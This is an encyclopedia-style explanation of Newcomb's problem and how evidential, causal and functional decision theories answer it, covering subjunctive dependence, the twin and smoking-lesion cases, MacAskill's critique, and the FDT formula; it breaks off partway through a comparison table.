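# Logical decision theories and Newcomb's problem: when they take one box and when they take both

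## Newcomb's problem and the two older answers

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. An agent must take either one box or two, after somebody has predicted her choice and, based on that prediction, either put a million dollars in one of the boxes or left it empty. The problem divided the field between evidential decision theorists, who take one box, and causal decision theorists, who take both. Logical decision theories are a newer family that took shape around 2009. Their followers also take one box, but for a different reason than evidential decision theorists, and they take both in some problems that closely resemble Newcomb's.

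### The set-up

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 paper. Yudkowsky and Soares state it as follows in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the paper that named one of the logical theories. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B, which philosophers call one-boxing, or both boxes, which they call two-boxing. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if it predicted that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor has since gone away. The agent knows all of this, but not what the prediction was.

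| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dollars stand for utility, so the choice does not depend on the agent's feelings about gambling or on whether a second million would matter less to her than the first.

The details vary by author. In Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), the predictor is a superintelligence from another galaxy that has played the game a thousand times without a mistake. Many writers call the predictor Omega, as does Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online guide to the newer theories. The guide mentions that in the original version, box B stays empty if Omega expects a coin toss, which deters players from trying to escape prediction that way. It also points out that the predictor's skill need not be magical,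 since people tend to hold strong views about what they would do, and a look at someone's brain a few hours earlier might be enough to predict the choice.

The timing of the prediction matters as much as its accuracy. If the predictor decided whether to fill box B only after watching the agent choose, every decision theorist would take box B alone, as Yudkowsky notes. They disagree about Newcomb's problem because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty by the time the agent chooses, and nothing the agent does then can change that.

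### What one box is worth, and what two are worth

Evidential and causal theorists both hold that a rational agent performs the act with the highest expected utility. To find an act's expected utility, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability on the supposition that she performs the act, and adds up the results. The two camps disagree about how to suppose an act.

Arbital illustrates the difference with a standard pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is true, since somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much bolder claim, which suggests a second gunman was waiting nearby. We assess the first sentence by adding the news that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy to what we already know and revising our beliefs. For the second, we imagine that history changed at the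 moment of Oswald's decision, keep everything earlier the same, and work out what follows.

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) supposes her acts in the first way. She picks the act that would be the best news, given everything she already knows. News that she had taken only box B would make it 99% likely that the box was full, so she values one-boxing at

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

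News that she had taken both boxes would make it 99% likely that box B was empty, and leave a 1% chance that the predictor had slipped and she had collected everything:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

She takes one box. (Anyone who checks these sums against Yudkowsky and Soares will find $999,000 as the evidential value of one-boxing. That is a slip: they get $990,000 when they do the same arithmetic for their own theory.)

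One-boxing would have the higher expected value even with a far worse predictor. Let r be the predictor's accuracy, the same for one-boxers as for two-boxers. One-boxing then has an expected value of $1,000,000 × r. Two-boxing has an expected value of $1,001,000 × (1 − r) + $1,000 × r, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × r. The first is greater when r is above 0.5005, so an EDT agent takes one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. The threshold is this low because box A holds so little compared with box B. If box A held $500,000, the threshold would rise to 75%. With the original amounts, even a mediocre judge of character would be accurate enough, so doubts about whether a nearly perfect predictor could exist do little to weaken the evidential case.

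EDT does not always lead to taking one box. An agent who is already certain that she will take both boxes cannot calculate the expected payoff of taking only one, because she would have to condition on something to which she gives probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention Ellery Eells's "tickle defense" and Richard Jeffrey's "ratification", two additions to EDT that produce a version whose followers take both boxes. When philosophers call EDT the one-boxing theory, they mean the plain version, applied by an agent who has not already made up her mind.

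Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the second kind of supposition. A CDT agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, and she holds fixed whatever her act cannot cause. The contents of box B fall under that heading. She may have no idea whether the box is full, but she has some probability for it, q, and the same q goes into both sums:

- Only box B: q × $1,000,000.
- Both boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which equals q × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

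Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000 whatever q is, so she can decide without estimating q.

A CDT agent who understands herself expects to take both boxes and expects the predictor to have foreseen this, so her probability q that box B is full is about 0.01. She values two-boxing at $11,000, as the EDT agent does, but she values one-boxing at $10,000, which is $980,000 less than the EDT agent does. The EDT agent expects to find box B full if she takes only that box, because people who do so usually find it full, whereas the CDT agent thinks box B is almost certainly empty whatever she chooses, so she sees leaving box A behind as giving up $1,000.

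Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write both theories in one notation that isolates the disagreement. Let A be an act, and let K be a state of everything the act has no causal influence on, which here means whether box B is full. Let u(K, A) be the payoff when the agent does A and K holds. For Newcomb's problem their formulas reduce to these:

- EDT: the value of A is the sum, over every K, of Pr(K | A) × u(K, A).
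- CDT: the value of A is the sum, over every K, of Pr(K) × u(K, A).

Pr(K | A) is the probability of K given that the agent does A, and Pr(K) is its probability without that supposition. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that using either one to evaluate A has some appeal. Pr(K) is appealing because it seems strange to let an act bear on the probability of something it cannot affect. But an agent who wants to know how she would fare by doing A cares only about the situations in which she does A, and in those situations the probability of K is Pr(K | A).

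### The argument for both boxes and the argument from wealth

Two-boxers usually appeal to a principle called dominance rather than to a calculation. If the agent knew that box B was full, she would take both boxes, because she would rather have $1,001,000 than $1,000,000. If she knew that it was empty, she would still take both, because she would rather have $1,000 than nothing. The box is either full or empty, and she cannot affect which. Since she would take both boxes in either case, two-boxers conclude that she should take both without knowing which case she is in. Yudkowsky, who rejects this conclusion, illustrates the argument by imagining that box B has no back and that a friend who cannot signal to the agent stands behind it. Whether the friend sees a million dollars or an empty box, the agent would not make herself richer by leaving box A behind.

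The condition that the choice cannot affect the state is essential. Without it, a student could reason that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in either case she would prefer not to have studied, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is ignoring that studying changes her chance of passing. Two-boxers hold that Newcomb's problem involves no such mistake, because the predictor has already acted. Logical decision theorists reply that causation is not the only relation that should count here.

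One-boxers argue that their choice earns more. If a hundred people take only box B and a hundred take both, the first group leaves with $990,000 each on average and the second with $11,000 each. Yudkowsky reports the view that anyone with an elaborate reason for calling the second group rational is outwitting himself. The argument is nicknamed "Why ain'cha rich?", and *Newcomb University*, a philosophical dialogue about CDT, traces it to David Lewis in 1981 and James Joyce in 1999, among others. The dialogue also quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed's 2018 claim that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as water will wet us.

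Two-boxers accept the figures but deny that they prove anything about rationality. They say the predictor pays people for being irrational, much as a superintelligence might pay people for believing that the sky is green. Someone could want that payment and still be right that the sky is blue. In their view, one-boxers got rich because the million dollars was already there, and each could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. The two sides therefore also disagree about whether wealth is a fair test of a decision theory.

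### How philosophers divide

Nozick favoured taking both boxes, without much confidence. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, he wrote that he suspected an adequate solution would "go much deeper" than his paper had. He asked one-boxers how Newcomb's problem differs from other cases in which an act is only a symptom of some bad hidden condition, not a cause of it. In those cases, most people are content to follow dominance. If nobody could name a difference, he thought, two-boxers would still have to explain why the other cases seem clear and this one does not.

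According to Arbital, Nozick also once suggested averaging the evidential and causal expected utilities. In this problem, almost any weighting of the two leads to taking one box. The evidential expected utility is $979,000 higher for one box, while the causal expected utility is $1,000 higher for two, so an agent takes one box if it gives the evidential figure a weight of more than 1/980.

Half a century later the profession remains divided. The best count is in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, the figures from a 2020 poll of academic philosophers. Of 1,785 respondents, 714 skipped the question on Newcomb's problem or said that they did not know the issue well enough. Among the other 1,071, two boxes drew 39.03% and one box 31.19%, counting everyone who accepted the answer or leaned toward it. Another 30.81% gave some other response. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents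 could endorse more than one answer.)

Specialists are much less evenly split. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a separate commentary on the same poll, lists 48 decision theorists, of whom 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one, or about 35 people against 10. They may favour two boxes because they know the arguments better, or because they trained in a field where CDT is the most widely accepted theory, and a poll cannot separate the two explanations. PhilPapers also did not ask for reasons, so its results do not distinguish followers of EDT from followers of a logical theory, who would both have chosen one box.

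### A third answer and its names

For about thirty years after 1978, the debate was mostly between the two older theories. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave an account of expected utility in terms of counterfactuals, the second kind of supposition described above. They also answered Nozick's question by saying that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the cases in which an act is only a symptom. On their view, a rational agent must follow dominance in both kinds of case or in neither.

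Logical decision theorists reject that choice. Their common principle, in Arbital's wording, is "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory (TDT) in 2010, in a long paper from the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2017 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares presented functional decision theory (FDT). They called it entirely new, but listed people who had explored similar ideas, including Dai and the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier. They claimed as their own a single simple rule that does not need adjusting for each new problem.

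Logical decision theory (LDT) is the name for the whole family. It has no single agreed formula, and Arbital describes its members as proposals, none of which is clearly best in every respect. TDT is the early version, and the guide treats it as a useful special case. FDT and UDT are harder to separate because "updateless" is part of the name of Dai's theory but also describes any theory on which the agent chooses a policy, a complete rule for what to do after each possible observation. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that uses policies and is therefore updateless in this sense, although their paper uses single acts for simplicity. Isaacs and Levinstein also note that there are many versions of FDT.

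Lewis argued in 1981 that EDT amounts to an irrational policy of "managing the news", in which the agent acts to get good news about box B but does nothing to improve its contents. Isaacs and Levinstein think Lewis was right about EDT, but they argue that Newcomb's problem cannot show this, because followers of FDT also take one box and do not choose acts for their value as news. A causal theorist who wants to fault FDT therefore needs other objections. Isaacs and Levinstein say the likely ones are that it gives the wrong verdicts, that it relies on the wrong counterfactuals, and perhaps that its metaphysics is bad.

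## How a prediction can depend on a decision it was not caused by

Taking one box does not cause box B to be full, as both causal and logical decision theorists accept. Logical decision theorists claim that the act and the prediction both depend on the agent's decision function, which maps her beliefs, goals and observations to an act. She carries out this function when she chooses. The predictor worked out its result earlier and filled the box or left it empty accordingly. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

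### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this kind of dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Somebody enters 6288 + 1048 into each. No signal passes between the machines, but anyone who reads 7336 on one display can be almost sure that the other shows 7336 too, because both compute the same sum. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. They extend the idea to a system that contains an accurate model of the function, as a predictor's mind might.

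The match need not be perfect. A cosmic ray could strike one of the calculators and change its display, or the person reading it could make a mistake. The two displays are guaranteed to agree only if neither machine has erred. Similarly, a predictor that is right 99% of the time is still tied to the agent's function, though less closely than a perfect predictor would be.

Two calculators will agree about a sum even if they have no common designer. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a pair at opposite ends of the universe, one made by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic for themselves. Two calculators on Earth would be a weaker example, because they share a history of mathematics and engineering that might causally explain their agreement.

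On this account, causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays. Her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively, since a different display would have led her to write a different number. Correlation alone does not create subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, someone who knew of the coincidence could infer one colour from the other. But if the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

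Causation also runs in one direction, unlike the tie between the calculators. The scribe's note depends on the display, not the reverse, but either calculator's answer can be inferred from the other's, whichever machine finished first. That is why the order of events in Newcomb's problem does not trouble a logical decision theorist. The prediction came before the act, but the fact about what the function yields has no date, so neither came before it.

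An FDT agent compares her options by supposing, for each one, that her decision function outputs it. She lets everything that subjunctively depends on this output vary with it and holds the rest fixed. A CDT agent supposes only that her one physical act is different. It is hard to say what it means to suppose that a function has an output it does not have, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no full answer.

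### The prisoner's dilemma against a twin

The idea is easiest to apply when two people carry out the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her perfect psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know that they reason the same way from the same considerations.

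A CDT agent follows the dominance argument and defects, since defecting brings her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation corresponding to a full box B. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

An FDT agent recognizes that both women are going through the same reasoning. If it leads them both to cooperate, she gets a million, and if it leads them both to defect, she gets a thousand, so she cooperates. She doesn't consider the outcome in which she defects while her twin cooperates, because the same function must give the same answer to the same question.

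An EDT agent also cooperates, because her cooperation is evidence that her twin cooperates. The twin case therefore distinguishes FDT from CDT but leaves open whether FDT is equivalent to EDT.

### Why a lesion is not a predictor

The usual test is the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer only 1% of the time. The agent must decide whether to smoke, and she can neither detect the lesion nor do anything about it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000.

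In the simplest version, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. For an EDT agent, this is equivalent to Newcomb's problem. Refraining is worth $990,000, the same as taking one box, and smoking is worth $11,000, the same as taking both, so she refrains. The CDT agent treats her chance of cancer as fixed and smokes for the extra $1,000.

FDT agents take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem, a combination that Gibbard and Harper had ruled out for a rational agent. They take one box because the predictor builds a model of the agent and reads off her choice, so the prediction would have been different if her decision function had produced a different output. They smoke because the lesion does not model her, and a different output would leave her arteries and her chance of cancer unchanged.

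Yudkowsky had earlier illustrated the difference between Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem in a way that doesn't require accepting any of this theory. A CDT agent would eagerly accept a binding commitment to take one box if it took effect before the predictor made its prediction, because the commitment would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing. She would reject a binding commitment to refrain from smoking, even one that took effect before the cancer spread, because it would gain her nothing. So the two problems are not alike by a causal theorist's own standards. It doesn't follow that she should take one box if she hasn't committed herself. A causal theorist can say that the problems differed because she had a chance to influence the predictor, which she no longer has when she stands before the boxes.

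When Yudkowsky and Soares work the lesion problem out in full, they have to add a complication. The lesion affects what the agent wants, so they give people with the lesion a liking for smoking worth $1,000 and everyone else a slight distaste for it. The agent cannot tell which preferences she has. Two decision functions could therefore be in charge of her body, one for each set of preferences. Let p be her probability that she has the lesion, and let q be the probability that the function belonging to people without it would also lead to smoking. An agent who has the lesion, and values outcomes accordingly, compares:

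- Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000).
- Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000).

The $10,000 is the value of a 1% chance of escaping cancer, and the $990,000 is the value of a 99% chance. Smoking has the higher expected value, by p × $1,000. The probability of the lesion is p in both lines because whether she has it doesn't depend on either function's output.

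Yudkowsky and Soares solve the smoking lesion problem, but they call it "badly confused" and advise philosophers to drop it. It requires an agent who is ignorant of her own desires. It also requires the EDT agent to hold a false belief, because if she lived among people who reason as she does, none of them would smoke, and smoking would not be evidence about lesions. An EDT agent who can feel her craving can also use Ellery Eells's "tickle defense". The craving is already evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds no more, so she may as well smoke. The problem is therefore a poor argument against EDT, but it does show which correlations an FDT agent keeps and which she discards when she imagines acting differently.

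### How much of a person the predictor must model

The predictor's model could be a mental picture of the agent, a page of notes or a computer simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares require only that the predictor base its prediction on what the model does. This leaves open how much of the agent the model has to capture. A complete copy of a human mind would be enough, but if the model had to be that complete, the theory would hardly apply to any predictor that could plausibly exist.

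Soares separates a person from her decision function by imagining Omicron, the little sister of the usual predictor Omega. Omicron can't predict what you would draw if somebody handed you a pen, because the drawing might depend on your mood, a conversation that morning or the wind on your face. But she can easily predict whether you will take one box. If you have settled views, you make that choice through a short piece of reasoning about a few sums of money. Omicron can go through the same reasoning, and she doesn't need to get anything else about you right.

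Soares therefore denies that he, as a whole person, controls the past. In his account, a decision procedure controls what happens after each point where something carries it out. Omicron carried it out before filling the box, and the procedure controls nothing earlier than that. He grants that the line between person and procedure blurs for somebody who is still torn about Newcomb's problem, since her temperament and the last argument she heard may decide her choice. To predict that choice, Omicron would have to know much more about her, because knowing what CDT and FDT each recommend would not be enough without knowing which one she was going to follow.

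The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also rejects CDT and takes one box, but he finds the idea of controlling the past much stranger than Soares does. His main example is two perfect copies of a deterministic program, running in identical rooms with a whiteboard in each. Whatever one copy writes, the other writes too, even if the rooms are light-years apart. Carlsmith is willing to say that each copy controls the other's whiteboard, and that a choice made on Friday can in this sense control what was true on Monday. He does not mean that anyone changes the past, for example by filling a box B that had been empty. He points out that in a deterministic world the future is fixed too, and people still think they decide it.

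Carlsmith is unsure how far this extends. His sense of control is strongest when his copy would write whatever he wrote on the board, whatever his reason for writing it. It is weaker when the match holds only for one kind of choice made for one kind of reason, as in the Omicron case. He thinks he should still take one box there, but he finds this less intuitive. He is also unsure how common this kind of dependence is in ordinary life. Someone who votes in the hope that her choice means similar people will vote too may be reasoning so unusually that hardly anyone else's choice is linked to hers.

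In an exchange with Soares, Carlsmith expected the apparent influence at a distance to keep feeling somewhat magical, because he identifies with his whole self and not with a procedure that some distant creature might share. Soares answered with an example of two people on opposite sides of a room who face the same simple game and do the same calculation. He said that the calculation governs them both and that neither controls the other. This answers the worry about influence at a distance, and it may be the better way to describe the situation. It makes no difference to the choice, since Carlsmith and Soares both expect to find the million if they take one box.

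It matters how widely people share a decision function. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique drawn from his referee report on the FDT paper, objects that an FDT agent supposes a different output for FDT in general and not just for herself. His example is a man deciding whether to have children. The man is certain that children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, the man would probably never have been born. Following FDT, he therefore has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in his position stays childless and lives better. Schwarz asks why the agent should not make the more modest supposition "I am the kind of agent who chooses" this or that in the present problem, which is an ordinary fact about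 one person.

Part of the answer is that an FDT agent imagines changing only the output for her own beliefs, preferences and observations, not the actions of every follower of the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares gave people with and without the lesion separate functions merely because they felt differently about smoking. A father and son deciding whether to have children will differ in far more than that, so in a realistic case the father's choice would seldom vary with the son's. But this reply doesn't help with Schwarz's case, because he stipulates that they faced the same choice. The reply also needs a standard for when two people share a decision function. If the inputs have to match exactly, hardly any two people share one. If they need only match in the respects that matter, someone has to say which respects those are.

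### A predictor who goes by nationality

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) argues that most predictors would not model the agent's decision function at all. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, the predictor might just ask where the agent is from. It might instead know how the agent has behaved before, or paint the transparent box green because green is the agent's favourite colour and the agent will struggle to leave that box behind. Each method might beat chance, which is enough for a Newcomb problem. None of them seems to involve anything like the agent's own reasoning, so an FDT agent should treat the match between prediction and choice as mere correlation and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes FDT's appeal, because the attraction of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its prediction.

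Several people replied in the comments below his essay, and most accept the verdict on nationality. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper, said the choice depends on whether the predictor relies on something you can control by deciding or something you can't, such as being Scottish. If it relies on your nationality, the employee said, you should take the extra $1,000. Another commenter noted that if the predictor never fills the box for the English, an Englishwoman cannot get the million whatever she does. An EDT agent who knows she is English would also see this and take both boxes.

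EDT and FDT lead to different choices if the agent does not know where she is from. Suppose that half the players are Scots, that 80% of Scots take one box, that 80% of the English take both, and that the predictor fills the box for Scots only. An EDT agent who was adopted as a baby and never learned her origins would treat one-boxing as evidence that she was born Scottish, so she would value it at $800,000, against $201,000 for two-boxing. An FDT agent would take both boxes because her birthplace does not depend on her decision function, just as the lesion does not in the smoking lesion problem.

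The example is a problem for anyone who supports FDT only by pointing out that one-boxers are richer, because one-boxers are also richer on average in this population. An FDT agent has to explain that they are richer because more of them are Scots, and that among people of either nationality the two-boxers do better by $1,000. A causal theorist argues the same way about the ordinary problem when she says that, among people whose box is full, the two-boxers do better. The FDT agent can use the argument here and reject it there only if the prediction depends on her decision function in the ordinary problem but not in this one, and average winnings cannot establish that.

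MacAskill's example of past behaviour is less clear than the one about nationality. If the predictor has watched you face this same problem before, and you decided in the same way, your earlier choices came from the function you are about to carry out. Predicting your choice from them is like predicting what a calculator will show after seeing it do the same sum last week. That looks like subjunctive dependence, even though the predictor knows nothing about how you reason. If the predictor knows only that you are punctual and pay your debts, the dependence is much harder to see.

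Abram Demski, a decision theorist who commented on MacAskill's draft, was more sympathetic to the objection than the other defenders. He agreed that FDT seems to lead to two-boxing more often than one would like, and thought any future account of what depends on what should address this. He also suggested that even a prediction based on nationality might depend slightly on your choice. Suppose a tenth of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, and the tale is part of why you choose as you do. When you imagine choosing differently, perhaps you should imagine that tenth choosing differently too, which would slightly alter what the predictor expects of Scots. Demski says that such a small change might not be enough to change the decision. Nobody in the exchange gives a rule for calculating its size, so cases between prediction from a full model and prediction from a bare statistic remain open.

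### Whether small changes flip the verdict

If an agent should take one box when a predictor models her and both boxes when a lesion-like process determines the contents, then the right answer must change at some point in a series of small steps between the two cases. MacAskill finds this implausible. He imagines a physical condition, S, that makes people inclined to take one box and also, by some blind mechanism, puts money in box B. An FDT agent takes both boxes. Now suppose instead that a person inspects S, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and puts the money in box B. This looks like a prediction, so presumably the FDT agent takes one box. MacAskill asks why it should matter that the causal chain ran through a person, and whether it would still matter if that person barely understood what she was doing.

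The most common reply is that every theory on which agents choose the best option has such switching points. A traveller choosing between two hotels switches when the price of one rises far enough above the price of the other, and nobody finds that mysterious. The same holds here if the agent is merely unsure whether the predictor modelled her decision function. Let d be her probability that a 99% accurate predictor did so, and suppose that otherwise the contents of the box don't depend on her decision function at all. One-boxing is better by $979,000 in expectation if there was a model and worse by $1,000 if there was not, so she should take one box whenever d is above 1/980, or about 0.1%. Near that point the two acts have almost the same expected value, so she loses little by choosing the wrong one.

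That deals with uncertainty, but MacAskill can describe an agent who knows every physical detail of S and of the person inspecting it. Assigning probabilities won't tell her whether a given crude process models her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that dependence weakens as the predictor's model gets worse, which suggests that it comes in degrees. If it does, the values of the two acts could change smoothly from one end of the series to the other. But Yudkowsky and Soares offer no way to measure the degree of dependence when the model is crude.

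The institute's employee challenged the example itself. On the simplest diagram of the case, S comes before the decision and influences it, and looking at S does not make S depend on the decision. So the FDT agent takes both boxes in both versions. This seems right if S is only a sign of one-boxing, like a gene that happens to be common among one-boxers. But a scan of the agent's brain, taken the day before, also inspects a physical condition that precedes and influences her decision, and a scan is supposed to be the standard case for taking one box. The difference must be that the scan shows the machinery that makes the decision, in enough detail to work out what it will do. Scans vary in quality, and a very poor one is not much more than a look at a sign. MacAskill's series of small steps can therefore be rebuilt between a look at a sign and a detailed scan, and none of those who replied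 says where along it the dependence begins.

### Which function a machine computes

The argument so far has assumed that there is a fact about which function a brain or a computer carries out, but MacAskill denies this too. Suppose a foreign calculator is identical to an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours would not and omits it wherever ours would. The foreign machine may compute the sum and then reverse its sign, in which case it computes a different function from ours. Or people there may write negative numbers without a mark and positive numbers with one, in which case the machines compute the same function in different notation. The physical facts fit both descriptions. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor ran your decision function depends on how someone chooses to read its symbols, and that an FDT agent should take one box on one reading and two on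 another.

One commenter replied that the labels do not matter as long as the two systems have the same structure. If your simulation outputs "deux boîtes" whenever you output "two boxes", you can compare the outcome in which you both take one box with the outcome in which you both take two. You and the simulation also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, and you ignore those differences because they do not affect the problem. The predictor's behavior supports this. It has to translate its model's result into a decision to fill box B or leave it empty, and if it translated backwards it would not be right 99% of the time. So something other than an observer's preference determines what the symbols stand for in Newcomb's problem.

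The reply works less well against a broader form of the worry. On most accounts of physical computation, a system computes a function if its states can be matched to the steps of the computation. With enough freedom in the matching, a great many systems compute a great many functions. MacAskill supposes that some process in the American economy happens to match your decision function. When you imagine choosing differently, you would then have to imagine a different economy too, and your choice between one box and two might depend on how the economy would differ. This is absurd, and the predictor's translation does not help, because nobody is using the economy to predict you.

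Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must not have this consequence, and that finding one is a large part of the difficulty. He gives two reasons for not abandoning FDT in the meantime. First, he thinks we need facts about which computation a system performs for other purposes, such as saying whether an animal is suffering, if suffering depends on what a brain computes. Second, anyone who reasons with subjective probabilities already accepts that a decision problem doesn't have a single correct set of probabilities. The first reason will persuade only people who share his view of the mind. He qualifies the second himself, noting that some existing looseness in a theory is no reason to be happy about adding more.

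## How functional decision theory arrives at one box

Once an agent accepts that the prediction depends on her decision function, she can work out what to do by simple arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares write FDT as a procedure that a person could carry out by hand or a programmer could build into a machine. The agent starts from her beliefs, imagines one scenario for each possible output of her function, calculates what each scenario is worth, and chooses the output whose scenario is worth the most. Agents who use EDT or CDT follow the same steps but construct the scenarios differently.

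### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares call each of these scenarios a hypothetical. They compare it to notes on scratch paper: the agent makes it to compare her options, and she need not believe that it describes the world. Their formula for FDT is:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

- P is the agent's probability distribution, which records how likely she thinks each state of affairs is. It covers mathematical facts as well as physical ones, including what her own decision function will output.
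- G is a graph of what depends on what. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first.
- x is what she has observed. In the standard problem she sees nothing that bears on the prediction, so x can be left out.
- A is the set of acts open to her, and a is any one of them. Here they are taking one box and taking both.
- V is the value of the outcome, and E gives its expected value.
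- "Argmax" picks out the a for which that expected value is highest.
- "Do" sets a node to a chosen value, here the node for her function's output.

The "do" operator comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed the mathematics of causal graphs. To apply it, the agent sets a node to a value, follows the arrows that lead out of it, and recalculates every node she reaches, leaving the others unchanged. For example, finding the pavement wet gives her reason to think it has rained, but wetting it with a hose does not, because the arrow runs from the rain to the pavement and she never follows an arrow backwards when applying "do".

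FDT(P, G, x) means different things on the two sides of the formula, which therefore only looks circular. On the left it is the act the calculation produces, while on the right it names a node in the agent's model, and Yudkowsky and Soares underline the letters there to mark the difference. The agent can have a node for her function's output before she knows what the output is, just as a student can write n for an unknown number. Her model also has to describe the procedure that uses the model. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene that shows how to construct something that contains an accurate description of itself.

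In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) summarize how FDT differs from CDT: "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." But they still treat FDT as a theory of which act to perform, not of which algorithm to have. The agent considers different outputs of the function she already has to choose an act.

### The graph for Newcomb's problem

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent, Fiona, who follows this formula exactly. In her graph for Newcomb's problem, two arrows lead out of the node for her function's output. One goes to her act, because her body does what the function outputs. The other goes to the prediction, because the predictor worked out what the function would output. Another arrow runs from the prediction to the contents of box B, and the contents and the act together determine her payoff. A separate node represents whether the predictor was right, which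 Fiona thinks is 99% likely. No arrow runs from her act to the prediction or to box B, so she does not believe her act sends a signal into the past.

Yudkowsky argues that the function's output needs its own node in the graph. The state of Fiona's brain that morning influenced both the prediction and her act, but he thinks a physical common cause isn't enough. Suppose you have inspected every part of two calculators that are about to multiply 678 by 987, and a reliable source has told you that the product is either 669,186 or 669,168. You don't know which number will appear, but you expect both calculators to show the same one, so you would refuse to pay even ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if the first shows 669,186 and the second 669,168. If only their physical histories linked the displays, your inspection would leave your doubts about them independent, and you would give that combination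 a one-in-four chance. The graph therefore needs a node for the product.

In the same way, Fiona could know every detail of her brain and of the predictor's notes without having worked out the result of the reasoning in them. Yudkowsky says only that uncertainty about a calculation follows the same rules as uncertainty about a cause, so both can go into the same diagram. He does not claim that abstract results exist somewhere in space and act on the physical world.

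### Running the numbers

To value one-boxing, Fiona sets the output node to "one box" and follows the arrows. In this hypothetical, she takes one box and box B is 99% likely to be full, so the hypothetical is worth $990,000. If she instead sets the node to "both boxes", she takes both and box B is 99% likely to be empty, so that hypothetical is worth $11,000. The first figure is higher, so the formula gives "one box", and Fiona takes one box.

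Carl, who follows CDT, uses the same "do" operator on the same problem but applies it to a different node. His formula has do(ACT = a) where Fiona's has do(FDT(P, G, x) = a). The only arrow out of the act leads to the payoff, so he recalculates only the payoff. The probability q that box B is full is therefore the same whether he imagines taking one box or both, and he expects $1,000 more from taking both. Arbital similarly describes followers of CDT and TDT as setting different nodes and then working forward through the graph by the same rules.

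Carl's estimate of q can change as he deliberates. The statistician Radford Neal, who defends two-boxing, describes this in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). Someone who starts out thinking the predictor expected one-boxing will become less confident of this as she moves towards taking both boxes. This doesn't change her decision, because two-boxing has the higher causal value at every q.

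Eve, who follows EDT, gets the same two figures as Fiona but reasons differently. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) show this in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* by applying all three theories to one graph. The graph has a node for the decision and another for the decision rule behind it, and the prediction depends on the rule. Eve treats her decision as evidence about her rule, so she reasons backwards from the decision to the rule, then forwards to the prediction and her payoff. Fiona sets the rule and reasons only forwards. Carl sets the decision, which cuts it off from the rule, so it gives him no information about the prediction.

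| | What the agent supposes | Chance that box B is full, if one box / if both | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT (Eve) | News of the act | 0.99 / 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
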